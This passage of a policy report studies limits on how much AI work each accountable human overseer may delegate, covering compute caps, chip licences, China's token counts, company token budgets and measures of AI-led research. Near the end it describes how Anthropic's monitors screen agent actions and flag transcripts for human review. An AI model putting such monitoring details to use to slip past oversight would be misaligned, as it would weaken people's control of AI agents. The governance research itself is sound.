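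Managers could also make trivial edits to restart the count. A manager who spent ten seconds on each edit could make 2,880 in an eight-hour day, more than enough for the 2,000 claims the cap allows. Every file would contain a human contribution, and no claim's count would exceed 50,000 tokens. A limit on computation between human contributions would therefore need a clear test of what counts as a contribution, such as whether the manager catches planted errors. A daily total avoids this problem because editing a file doesn't reduce the total.

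Under another of Aguirre's rules, if people use their own judgment to discard some of the models they train, the compute used on the discarded models doesn't count towards the one they keep. A regulator could apply the same idea to inference. If a manager chose between ten draft decisions, only one would count towards the limit, but if an insurer's software made the choice, all ten would count. A manager could still get the lower count without exercising any judgment, by picking the first draft every time.

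### The scale of the two caps

At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a single system running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s could process 500 million tokens a second, or about 43 trillion a day. That is roughly 43 times the world's daily use in mid-2024, as estimated by Litowitz and colleagues. The system could settle 864 million insurance claims a day.

Each of the insurer's managers may use 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, which averages 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 1/430,000 of Aguirre's cap. A footnote in *Keep the Future Human* equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, so a manager's allowance is about a quarter of one chip's peak speed.

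Speed limits on inference are rare even in proposals for strict international control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, of which four set compute thresholds and two cap speed. The two speed caps are Aguirre's and one by Miotti and colleagues, which is set at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, with licensing from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The agreement proposed by MIRI's technical governance team would monitor groups of chips from 16 H100s upwards. The table converts these figures into numbers of chips and claims managers.

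| Level | FLOP/s | H100s at peak speed | Claims managers at their cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, hard cap | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 432,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues, hard cap | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 43,200 |
| Smallest data centre that satellites reliably detect | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 43,200 |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 4,320 |
| Miotti and colleagues, licensing | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 432 |
| MIRI team, monitoring | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | 69 |
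| The whole insurer | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 4.6 | 20 |
| One claims manager | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.23 | 1 |

Large clusters are much easier to find than small ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten explain that its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and hotels. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre container. In the one study behind the satellite figure, a classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A data centre much larger than that might still go undetected if someone were trying to hide it.

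The insurer would need about five H100s running at peak speed. Chips often run well below peak when they generate text, but even at a tenth of peak speed, 46 would be enough. An inspector would already know where the insurer's offices were, but could not tell from outside whether the insurer used only the servers it had declared.

A regulator would have to rely on records instead, such as chip sales and cloud bills. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. If each performed like an H100, together they could do as much work as the proposed limit would allow 4.3 million claims managers.

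A limit in FLOP/s must also specify what kind of operation it counts. Aguirre's footnote treats 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips as equivalent to 1,000 H100s. Much of that tenfold difference probably comes from lower-precision arithmetic, in which a chip performs more operations per second by using shorter, less exact numbers. The 2024 version suggests using 16-bit operations as the standard, with conversion factors for others. Without a standard, two insurers with identical chips could report very different speeds.

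### Licences built into chips

Aguirre wants AI chips to enforce the limits themselves. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, would license computation in set amounts and could turn a model off by withholding the next licence. Several governors could share this power by requiring a minimum number of signatures for each licence.

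The governor could also limit a cluster's size, and therefore its speed, by giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. The 2024 version describes a more precise method, in which chips must wait between successive computations once the total computation behind the next one passes a threshold. The governor could check a chip's location by timing how long the chip takes to reply to signed messages, because a signal cannot travel faster than light.

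Similar controls already exist. Apple can remotely lock a stolen phone, and IBM and Intel sell computing capacity that customers unlock later. Aguirre believes current AI chips have the hardware needed for a first version. He also believes the governor would need only usage data, with no access to the models or to users' data. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and only Aguirre's doesn't use on-site inspectors.

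In Aguirre's example of implementing the caps, only clusters capable of at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s need regular permission from a governor. A per-overseer cap would require licences for individual chips. The insurer might receive 20 licences a day, each for 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the manager's signature could be one of those required. But a chip cannot detect which manager is responsible for the claim it is processing, so the insurer could use all 20 licences on one manager's claims.

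A compulsory wait might suit a claims department better. If the system had to wait 14.4 seconds after each of a manager's claims, it could settle at most 2,000 of that manager's claims in an eight-hour day, whatever model it used. The regulator would not have to measure compute or tokens, but it would have to make sure that the insurer didn't bundle several claims into one.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on known chips to keep working as thresholds fall, because the controls apply to each chip separately. The cost would rise as more organisations came under the rules. Their analysis covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. This omission could matter for an insurer that needs so little computing power.

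### Drawbacks and later proposals

Aguirre admits that the caps are far from a complete way to govern AI. As chips get faster, the rules would apply to smaller clusters and eventually perhaps to single processors. A per-overseer cap would have this problem from the start, since a manager's allowance is already less than one chip. Better algorithms could also force regulators to lower the caps. One study he cites found that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and he concedes that a limit would soon stop being useful if the same were true of the most capable AI.

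Caps might not slow that progress much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past improvements and estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop each one. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s.

Aguirre also expects objections about privacy, and says that at the national level the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation. *Beyond Training* says that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users far more than monitoring training runs. An insurer's queries would include medical records and details of people's homes, so a meter that recorded only quantities would be much easier to defend than one that recorded content.

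The same paper rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. These methods are ready only if the company running the model cooperates, and a company that doesn't might misreport which model it uses. If the insurer claimed to use a model half the size of the real one, a regulator who multiplied its tokens by FLOP per token would count only half of its compute. None of the 20 methods is adequate against a state with advanced capabilities.

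Other work discusses verifying inference without proposing a cap on it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the size and speed of inference compute among the claims one party might need to verify about another. The MIRI team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a practical reason for leaving the use of existing models alone. Many of their weights will already be public, so preventing people from running them is not feasible. *Chip Use Verification*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, would allow limits on a chip's FLOP/s, but only so that inspectors could tell permitted inference from forbidden training or other banned work. Even that may be hard to do quickly. The LessWrong post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* says its author knew of no prototype good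 enough to give confidence that such checks would substantially slow training.

There is an argument for limiting inference hardware even if training is the only concern. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement in which two countries pause work on more capable AI while their stock of chips doubles every six months. The chips that serve customers can also do research, so a country that broke the agreement later would have more computing power to do it with. In Gan's example, which uses illustrative assumptions, a country six months behind needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. A limit on the total number of chips would solve this problem, but a speed limit on each system would not, because companies could keep adding systems.

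Two proposals from 2026 for slowing AI research do not limit the volume of inference. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. If automated AI research posed severe risks, the think tank IFP would encourage companies to move resources from the dangerous work to other uses, including inference and new applications. This shift could slow the development of more powerful models while increasing the number of decisions that existing models make.

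## China's national token count and other measures of AI use

Any cap on tokens would depend on a reliable count. China's National Data Administration, the country's main data regulator, already publishes a national count, mainly to show how fast the AI industry is growing.

### The totals

In March 2026 the agency's head, Liu Liehong, told reporters that China was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day. The figure had been 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 100 billion at the start of 2024 (Zhu, *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*, 2026). Liu also introduced an official Chinese word for token, *ciyuan*, and called tokens "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand" (quoted in Gordon, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, 2026).

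A settlement unit is the unit a buyer and a seller use to work out a bill. An AI company pays for chips, electricity and data, while its customer wants a contract summarised or a program written. Charging by the token lets them agree on a price without agreeing on what the summary or program is worth. But a token count can be a poor guide to what the customer did with the product.

The table gives the published totals and the average per person, based on China's population of 1.4 billion. The figure for early 2025 comes from the Fujian provincial government (2026), which hosted the summit where officials announced it.

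| Date | Who gave the figure | Tokens a day | Tokens per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | National Data Administration | 100 billion | 71 |
| Early 2025 | Officials at the Digital China Summit | just over 1 trillion | about 700 |
| End of 2025 | National Data Administration | 100 trillion | 71,000 |
| March 2026 | National Data Administration | over 140 trillion | 100,000 |
| June 2026 | CCID | over 175 trillion | 125,000 |
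| June 2026 | CAICT | about 500 trillion | 357,000 |

CCID and CAICT are research institutes under the same ministry, but CAICT's figure for June, about 500 trillion tokens a day, is almost three times CCID's. CCID's figure appears in IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026), and CAICT's in 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). The higher figure is better known. News outlets had been using it since August, as in TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026), and a Tencent executive gave the same total for July, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China's 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026). None of these reports attributes it to the National Data Administration. In November, speakers at a press conference for the World Internet Conference were still citing 140 trillion for March, according to 人民网's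 *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026).

The lower figure fits the agency's series better. Daily use rose by 40 per cent in the first three months of 2026, from 100 trillion to 140 trillion tokens. Reaching 175 trillion by June would be a further rise of 25 per cent, while reaching 500 trillion would be a 3.6-fold increase in three months. Such a jump is possible, because companies were rolling out agents quickly, but the higher figure may also include tokens that the agency leaves out. CAICT says that June's total was nearly four times December's, which would put December slightly above 125 trillion, compared with the agency's figure of 100 trillion.

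The forecast in CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) doesn't settle whether China used 500 trillion tokens a day from July onwards. The forecast averages 274 trillion a day over the year. At 500 trillion a day, the second half of the year would come to 92 quadrillion tokens and the first half would add at least 18 quadrillion, which would put the total above the forecast.

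A person could read about 160,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On the higher figure, China uses more than twice that many per person each day. On the lower figure, the population could just about read all the tokens if it did nothing else. If the hypothetical insurer's cap of 100 million tokens a day per manager applied to all these tokens, China would need 5 million accountable overseers on the higher figure and 1.75 million on the lower.

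### What a token count includes

A token count can include the tokens a model reads, the tokens it writes, or both, with or without reasoning tokens. Agents also complicate counting because they read the same text many times.

Suppose an agent reads a 10,000-token file and then works in ten steps, writing 1,000 tokens at each. The model keeps no memory between steps, so each time the software sends it the file and everything the agent has written so far. Over the ten steps the model receives 145,000 tokens and writes 10,000, a total of 155,000. Most of the input is repeated text, and providers usually cache the work already done on it so that the model doesn't have to process it from scratch. The total is 20,000 if cached tokens are excluded, and 10,000 if only output is counted.

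The same job can count as 10,000, 20,000 or 155,000 tokens depending on which tokens are included, even if it ends in a single decision. A compute cap would be less sensitive to that choice, because reusing a cached token takes far less computation than processing a new one.

The difference between input and output is large in ordinary use too. In December 2025, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many companies' models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of 100 trillion tokens. The average request had grown to more than 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output. At that ratio, a national count of output alone would be about a sixteenth of a count of both.

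No published definition appears to specify which of these tokens the Chinese totals include. *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* ("Tokens are becoming a new yardstick for AI economics, but we don't yet know how to count them"; 虎嗅, 2026) tries to infer this from companies' figures.

Google has published two token totals, one almost four times the other. Its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, was handling about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day. Across all of Google's products, the total was 3,200 trillion a month, or about 107 trillion a day.

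ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, reports 180 trillion tokens a day. The essay suggests that this may be a wide count, like Google's 107 trillion, and that CAICT's 500 trillion for all of China may be one too. Comparing either with the 22 trillion a day that OpenAI reported in April would be misleading, because OpenAI's figure covered only its API. ByteDance's total would be 36 per cent of CAICT's national figure, but it is larger than the 175 trillion that CCID gives as the national minimum for June. Unless ByteDance grew very quickly over the summer or ran much of its AI abroad, its count and CCID's must use different definitions.

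ByteDance's AI models bring in about $4 billion a year, or roughly six cents per million tokens. A likely reason the figure is so low is that many of the tokens go into free products. A regulator who collected only billing records would miss these tokens, along with any that an insurer used on a model it had built itself.

Adding up companies' reports can instead count the same tokens more than once. The hypothetical insurer might buy its claims software from a firm that rents a model from a cloud provider, which licenses it from the developer. If the software firm, the cloud provider and the developer each reported the 50,000 tokens used on a claim, a national total would include 150,000. New, Meyjes and Carson (2025), in *The U.S. Needs A Generative AI Intensity Index*, warn of this double counting and say that a long chain of suppliers can also credit the tokens to the wrong industry.

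Tokens can also be produced in one country and used in another. OpenRouter users put more than 23 trillion tokens through GLM-5.3-Flash in under a week, before the Chinese company Zhipu released the model. Zhipu says that Chinese chips handled all of them. If a customer in Brazil sent some of those requests, the tokens would count toward China's production and Brazil's use. For a per-overseer cap, they would presumably count in the country where the overseer is accountable for the result.

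### The same text in different tokens

Even with an agreed definition, two models can turn the same text into different numbers of tokens. The software that splits text, called a tokenizer, has a fixed vocabulary of words and fragments, which can differ between models. A word in the vocabulary takes one token, and the tokenizer splits any other word into several. Languages that were rare in the data used to build the vocabulary tend to need more tokens for the same text.

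When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it published counts for one short greeting in 20 languages under its old and new tokenizers.

| Language | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 tokens | 24 tokens |
| Chinese | 34 tokens | 24 tokens |
| Gujarati | 145 tokens | 33 tokens |

If these ratios held for longer texts, an insurer using the old tokenizer in Gujarati could have processed less than a fifth as many claims as one working in English before reaching the same token cap. The new tokenizer would have removed most of that disadvantage without any change to the claims. The same switch would cut a count of 500 trillion tokens of Chinese text to about 353 trillion.

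Pictures, sound and video make token counts even harder to compare, because each model divides them up in its own way. New and colleagues also point to research on dynamic tokenization, where a model adjusts how it splits text to suit the content, so the number of tokens in a sentence could depend on the text around it.

In November 2026, Liu said the agency would improve China's standards for metering and billing tokens (第一财经, *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景*, 2026). But billing standards may not be enough for a cap, because companies that may like to report high token counts to an agency promoting growth would want to report low ones under a cap.

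### Checking the total against compute

A regulator could test a national token count by checking whether the country has enough chips to produce it. At the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 exaFLOP/s of AI computing capacity, or about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). At peak speed, those chips could do about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations a day.

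If every token took 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, as in the insurer's model, 500 trillion tokens would take 10²⁶ FLOP a day. This is about as much as a frontier training run, and more than half of China's theoretical capacity. Such a high share is hard to believe, since many of the chips were training models and chips generating text often run well below their peak. The lower count of 175 trillion tokens would take only 19 per cent of capacity.

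The higher count could still be right. The average token may take much less compute than a token in the insurer's model, or the count may include many cached tokens. A regulator can use chip capacity to rule out an absurdly high total, but would need to know the average compute per token to choose between 175 and 500 trillion.

Electricity use is an even weaker check. Power use by China's internet data services rose by over 40 per cent in a year, according to 央视财经's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026), and Xinhua puts the growth in AI computing capacity at 177 per cent. Daily tokens grew almost a hundredfold during 2025. The periods don't match exactly, and data services do much besides AI, but someone tracking only electricity use would have missed most of the growth in tokens.

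### What people use the tokens for

None of the Chinese totals separates tokens used for decisions from other tokens. Several studies of what people use AI for give some idea of how large the share used for decisions might be.

Programming accounts for a large share of AI use. The OpenRouter study found that programming's share of tokens rose from about 11 per cent in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because it attracts developers, but other data also suggest that programming is a common use. Early reports in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models, found that over a third of use involved computer and mathematical tasks, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation*. Writing a program is not usually a decision in the relevant sense, though the finished program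 may make thousands of decisions.

The Economic Index also separates tasks that people delegate to the model from tasks they work on with it. In its September 2025 edition, 77 per cent of business use through the API was delegation, compared with about half of conversations in Claude's app. Businesses seem to hand over whole tasks more readily when they connect a model directly to their software, as the hypothetical insurer would.

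New and colleagues describe a study by OpenAI's economists of more than 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025. The economists classed 49 per cent of messages as asking for information or advice, 40 per cent as asking for a finished piece of work such as a draft, and 11 per cent as neither.

Whether people delegate work to AI or ask it for advice does not show who makes the decision. A company that has AI draft a contract still chooses whether to sign it, while a manager who asks for advice on every claim and always follows it decides very little. New and colleagues also note that usage data record the exchange with the model but not what anyone did with the answer.

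The Anthropic and OpenAI percentages are also shares of conversations or messages rather than tokens. One long programming session can use more tokens than hundreds of short questions, so multiplying China's total by 77 per cent would not give the number of delegated tokens.

The percentages here are invented to illustrate the range. If 1 per cent of China's tokens went into decisions, at 50,000 tokens each, the lower total for June would imply 35 million AI decisions a day. A 10 per cent share of the higher total would imply a billion. Varying the number of tokens per decision could widen the range much further.

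Tokens may still be useful for economic research. Michigan Public reports that the economists Nicola Borri, Yukun Liu and Aleh Tsyvinski have studied the growth of AI use with data on 380 trillion tokens, which is less than China uses in a day on the higher count.

### An "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, measures AI production in the United States without a token count. It starts with projections of how much electricity AI data centres use. Korinek and McKelvey use the mix of chips and the power each draws to calculate how many hours the chips ran, then multiply by the rental price per hour. By this estimate, the country used $219 billion worth of AI computing in 2025, up from $90 billion in 2024 and $37 billion in 2023. Computation grew faster than spending, at about 213 per cent a year, because newer chips do more computation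 per dollar.

Korinek and McKelvey next adjust for quality. They find the cheapest model at each level of performance on OpenRouter and track its price per token, which fell by about 97 per cent a year. A dollar therefore bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality as a year earlier. But models had also become wordier, and their answers to benchmark questions were growing 2.2 times as long each year. For 2024, when spending grew 2.45 times, the calculation is roughly:

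growth in inference output = 2.45 × 35 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 39 times

Dividing a token count by 2.2 gives something closer to a count of answers, which is more useful for measuring decisions.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate an "AI GDP" by treating all data centres and AI laboratories as an island that sells answers to the human economy and buys electricity and labour from it. In 2025 the island produced about $110 billion of model training and $164 billion of AI services, and bought about $23 billion of power and labour. Its GDP was therefore around $251 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Adjusted for quality, its GDP grew by about 2,600 per cent a year.

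Because this method starts from electricity and chips, it would cover some of the use that billing records miss, such as free chatbots and models that companies run for themselves in data centres. It would also give a government an independent figure to compare with the totals that companies report.

Korinek and McKelvey's estimate relies on some large assumptions. Little data exists on how companies divide their chips between training and inference, so they assume an equal split. If inference's share rose from 50 to 70 per cent, their estimate would miss a 40 per cent increase in inference. They also acknowledge that benchmark scores may not correspond to economic value, let alone to the number of decisions. If an insurer paid more for a better model but settled the same number of claims, its measured output would rise. The method also works at the level of a whole country and can't assign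 a share of the electricity to one claims manager.

### An index of AI intensity

In October 2025, New and colleagues proposed a Generative AI Intensity Index, published through the American policy group SeedAI, that would measure AI use closer to the level of the individual company. Brookings' *Counting AI* later included the index in a plan for improving US national statistics.

The index is meant to measure how much firms use AI, which surveys that ask only whether they use it cannot do. About 18 per cent of US firms told the Census Bureau in December 2025 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. A firm where two people occasionally ask a chatbot for help gives the same answer as a law firm that puts thousands of contracts through a model. For the index, AI providers would report how much their business customers use, and statisticians would convert text, images, audio and video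 into a common unit, the Normalized Token Equivalent. They would then group the totals by the customers' industry and region.

Much of the data already exists, because providers meter tokens for billing. New and colleagues cite figures showing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta together accounted for about 86 per cent of business use. Brookings wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to set rules for measuring tokens and protecting privacy. Such rules would also help with a cap by making different insurers' token counts comparable.

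New and colleagues acknowledge that the index would miss models that companies run on their own machines and employees' use of personal accounts at work. It would also be vulnerable to what they call "token inflation". As tokens become cheaper, a business process that once used thousands may use millions to produce the same result.

One suggested measure divides a firm's total token count by its number of employees or users. This resembles a per-overseer measure but can give very different results. Suppose the hypothetical insurer employs 1,000 people and its 20 claims managers together use 2 billion tokens a day, an average of 2 million per employee. If the insurer moved 18 of the managers to sales and left the other two responsible for all the claims, the average per employee would stay the same, but the number of tokens per claims manager would rise from 100 million to 1 billion.

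The index would also combine and anonymise the data before publishing it, so that nobody could identify a firm. This is suitable for industry statistics, but an inspector couldn't use the published data to enforce a cap.

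## Company token budgets and usage rankings

Several large companies already count tokens for each employee. Some first used the count to encourage staff to use AI, then began setting limits when the bills grew. These limits are the closest existing practice to a trial of a per-overseer cap, although the companies set them to save money, not to limit how much AI decides.

### Meta's ranking

In November 2025, Meta told employees that their results from using AI would be a core part of their next performance reviews, according to 卜 in *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了*. One employee built a ranking of staff by token use and called it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. The ranking tracked more than 85,000 people and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard", according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*.

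The ranking showed a total of 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. That averages 23.6 million per employee per day, almost 150 times what a person could read in eight hours but about a quarter of the hypothetical insurer's cap for each manager. 卜 adds that the total later reached 73.7 trillion, which would be 28.9 million per employee per day.

The reports that give a source for these totals all name The Information, a technology news site that obtained the internal data, so they count as one piece of evidence. They also disagree about the heaviest user. The Decoder says this person "averaged" 281 billion tokens, while 张's *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错* gives 281 billion as the total for the 30 days. The 30-day total is far more plausible, because 281 billion a day would be 14 per cent of the whole company's use. That total works out to 9.4 billion tokens a day, about 400 times the average.

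It isn't clear which tokens the ranking counted. The title "Cache Wizard" suggests that the ranking tracked cached text, which agents send to the model repeatedly. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* calculates that 60.2 trillion tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, or about $15 per million. If much of the total was cached input, which providers usually sell at a large discount, the real cost would have been much lower.

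Some of the use was padding. The Decoder reports that employees raised their totals by leaving agents running for hours, and some by having agents work on several tasks at once. Developers told The Pragmatic Engineer that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and one blamed some outages on careless AI-generated code. These are anecdotes, and none of them shows how much of the 60.2 trillion tokens was wasted.

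Fortune (2026) reported in April that the ranking went offline two days after the news broke. A notice in its place said someone had shared the ranking's data outside the company, which confirms that the ranking existed but not that the totals were right. Meta said it had not asked the employee to take the ranking down. The same month, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, warned staff against using AI for its own sake and wrote that token use did not measure impact.

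In June, Meta told some 6,000 employees in a memo that it expected internal AI use to cost billions of dollars in 2026, according to 机器之心's *员工骂高管、限token使用量、扎克伯格承认犯错* (2026). Meta planned to cap employees' spending on tokens, track it in real time on a dashboard called AI Gateway and send alerts about sudden increases. A more formal budget system is due in 2027.

In September, Meta told engineers that it would not judge their impact by token counts, according to accounts in The Information and WIRED cited in Cornelißen (2026), *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*. A spokesperson said Meta had always judged people by their contributions, though some employees remembered it differently. Meta still counted tokens as a cost.

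### From encouraging use to limiting it

Other companies made the same change. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, puts spending by the most enthusiastic firms at $7,500 per employee per month. Agents call a model repeatedly, and companies' bills tripled even as the price per token fell sharply. The table combines Constantin's account with 卜's.

| Company | Reported change in 2026 |
|---|---|
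| Meta | Announced caps on staff token spending, with central tracking and alerts |
| Amazon | Closed its ranking of staff by AI use |
| AT&T | Limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant |
| Uber | Spent its annual budget for Anthropic's tools within months, then capped staff use |
| ServiceNow | Also spent its annual Anthropic budget within months, and began to monitor each employee's daily use |
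| Walmart | Capped staff use |

Companies seem to have disclosed little about the size of these limits. 卜 and 张 give no figures for Meta's caps or for the limits that some venture capital firms set because tokens were costing thousands of dollars a day. A regulator looking for a limit that a company had already tried would learn very little from these reports.

There is also much less evidence about how staff respond to limits than about how they respond to rankings. The investment firm Citadel says that customers are moving to cheaper models more quickly, according to 卜. An index of the average price customers pay per million tokens more than doubled between December and May, but by 11 June it had fallen for seven trading days in a row. Switching to cheaper models would lower the index, but so would price cuts, and the index covers the whole market, not just companies with caps.

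Employees could also run fewer tasks or move work to personal accounts. There seems to be no good evidence yet of how often either happens. A cap would give people another reason to use personal accounts, which New and colleagues already list as a gap in their proposed index of AI use.

Meta wants its engineers to use its own coding assistant, MetaCode, instead of Claude, though they may still use outside models. Anthropic's bills to Meta would then fall even if engineers delegated just as much work to AI. AI Gateway could cover both assistants, but Meta runs it.

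These budgets also apply to the person using the AI, who may not be the one responsible for the results. 张 reports that each manager in parts of Meta's Applied AI division directly supervises about 50 people. If all 50 used the company's average of 23.6 million tokens a day, their manager would be responsible for about 1.2 billion. That is almost 12 times the insurer's cap, even though each employee would be well within a personal limit of 100 million tokens. A per-overseer cap would have to apply to the combined tokens of everyone who reports to the overseer.

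### What happens when tokens become a target

Fortune (2026) connects the rankings with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. Amazon told employees that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching it anyway. Employees can therefore treat a token count as a target even when the company says it won't affect their reviews.

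A ranking encourages people to use more tokens, whether or not the AI makes more decisions, while a cap encourages them to get more decisions out of each token. Suppose an employee's AI system normally makes 100 decisions a day at 50,000 tokens each, and an inspector uses that average to estimate decisions from tokens. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Tokens a day | Actual decisions | Inspector's estimate |
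|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking or cap | 5 million | 100 | 100 |
| Ranking, with an agent left running to pad the total | 20 million | 100 | 400 |
| Cap, with half as many tokens per decision | 2.5 million | 100 | 50 |

If the company replaced its ranking with the cap, token use would fall by 87.5 per cent, but the AI would decide just as much as before. Someone who saw only the token count might report that the company was delegating far less to the AI.

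For a regulator, the error under a cap is worse, because the count would make a company look more restrained than it was. The company might first cut waste, such as an agent running overnight for no reason, and later shorten the model's reasoning or leave out part of a claimant's file. The token count would fall either way.

A regulator could also set the cap too high by basing it on average use at a company like Meta while employees were being ranked by token use. That average would include tokens used only to raise someone's rank, so employees could delegate far more work before they reached the limit. Usage data from a period when nobody was rewarding or limiting tokens would be a safer guide.

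Amazon now uses a different measure, which it calls normalised deployments, to assess whether engineers regularly produce useful code with AI, according to 卜, who cites the Financial Times. This measure is closer to what the company wants from its engineers, but they could still inflate it, for instance by splitting one change into several small releases.

### Anthropic's estimate of AI-led work

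Researchers could check conclusions drawn from token counts against a direct estimate of delegated work. Anthropic published such an estimate for its own research and development in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of this work AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which were the most specific types of task. Claude investigated how staff did each type of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude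 model then rated the level of automation.

The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads". AI was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

Using Claude to rate Claude's work makes it possible to cover thousands of tasks, but the investigator and the rater could have the same blind spots. The figure is also a share, so it doesn't show how much work was done. If total research had doubled since February, the amount led by Claude would have grown more than 52-fold, rather than 26-fold.

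AI can lead work without deciding its outcome. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote a definition of AL4 in which a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". They point out that this does not require the human to understand the output. A researcher who approves work without understanding it has hardly chosen the result, so AI may have decided some of the 26 per cent, even with human approval.

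Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to pause that work until they could, and repeated failures would lead to wider restrictions. The auditor would define the piece of work by its purpose and effect, whether it took one agent run or hundreds, while a token cap would treat those two cases very differently.

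Anthropic also reports how it monitors agents. One system checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of those go to human reviewers.

This is a rare published count of what are called AI decisions, but each of the billion is apparently a single step in a task, such as running a command. Settling one insurance claim would take many such steps. If Anthropic also published how many tokens its agents used in August, dividing that number by a billion would give the average tokens per step. Estimating the tokens per claim would also require the number of steps in a claim.

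The compute figures cover one week in July and show how Anthropic divided its compute between AI development and safety research. Anthropic warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the split doesn't show how much effort went into safety.

### Proposed metrics for AI research

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies have automated their own research. They are especially interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. The table lists the metrics most relevant to a per-overseer cap.

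| Metric | What a company would record | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Staff answers about AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on reviewing AI output | Hours don't show how hard people concentrated |
| Defects in AI output | The share of outputs with faults, by level of review | Companies may define faults and reviews differently |
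| Distribution of compute | FLOP used for training, experiments, internal inference and customers | Efficiency gains and customer demand also change the split |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all research spending | Larger training runs also raise it |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and with whose approval | Approval may be a formality |

The most useful compute figure for a limit on delegation is internal inference, which includes the company's own coding and research agents. If internal inference doubled in a year while inference for customers grew by 20 per cent, the ratio between them would rise by about 67 per cent. Chan and colleagues would treat this as a possible sign of more automation, but they don't treat either compute metric as a measure of oversight. A company could double its internal inference with or without careful reviewers.

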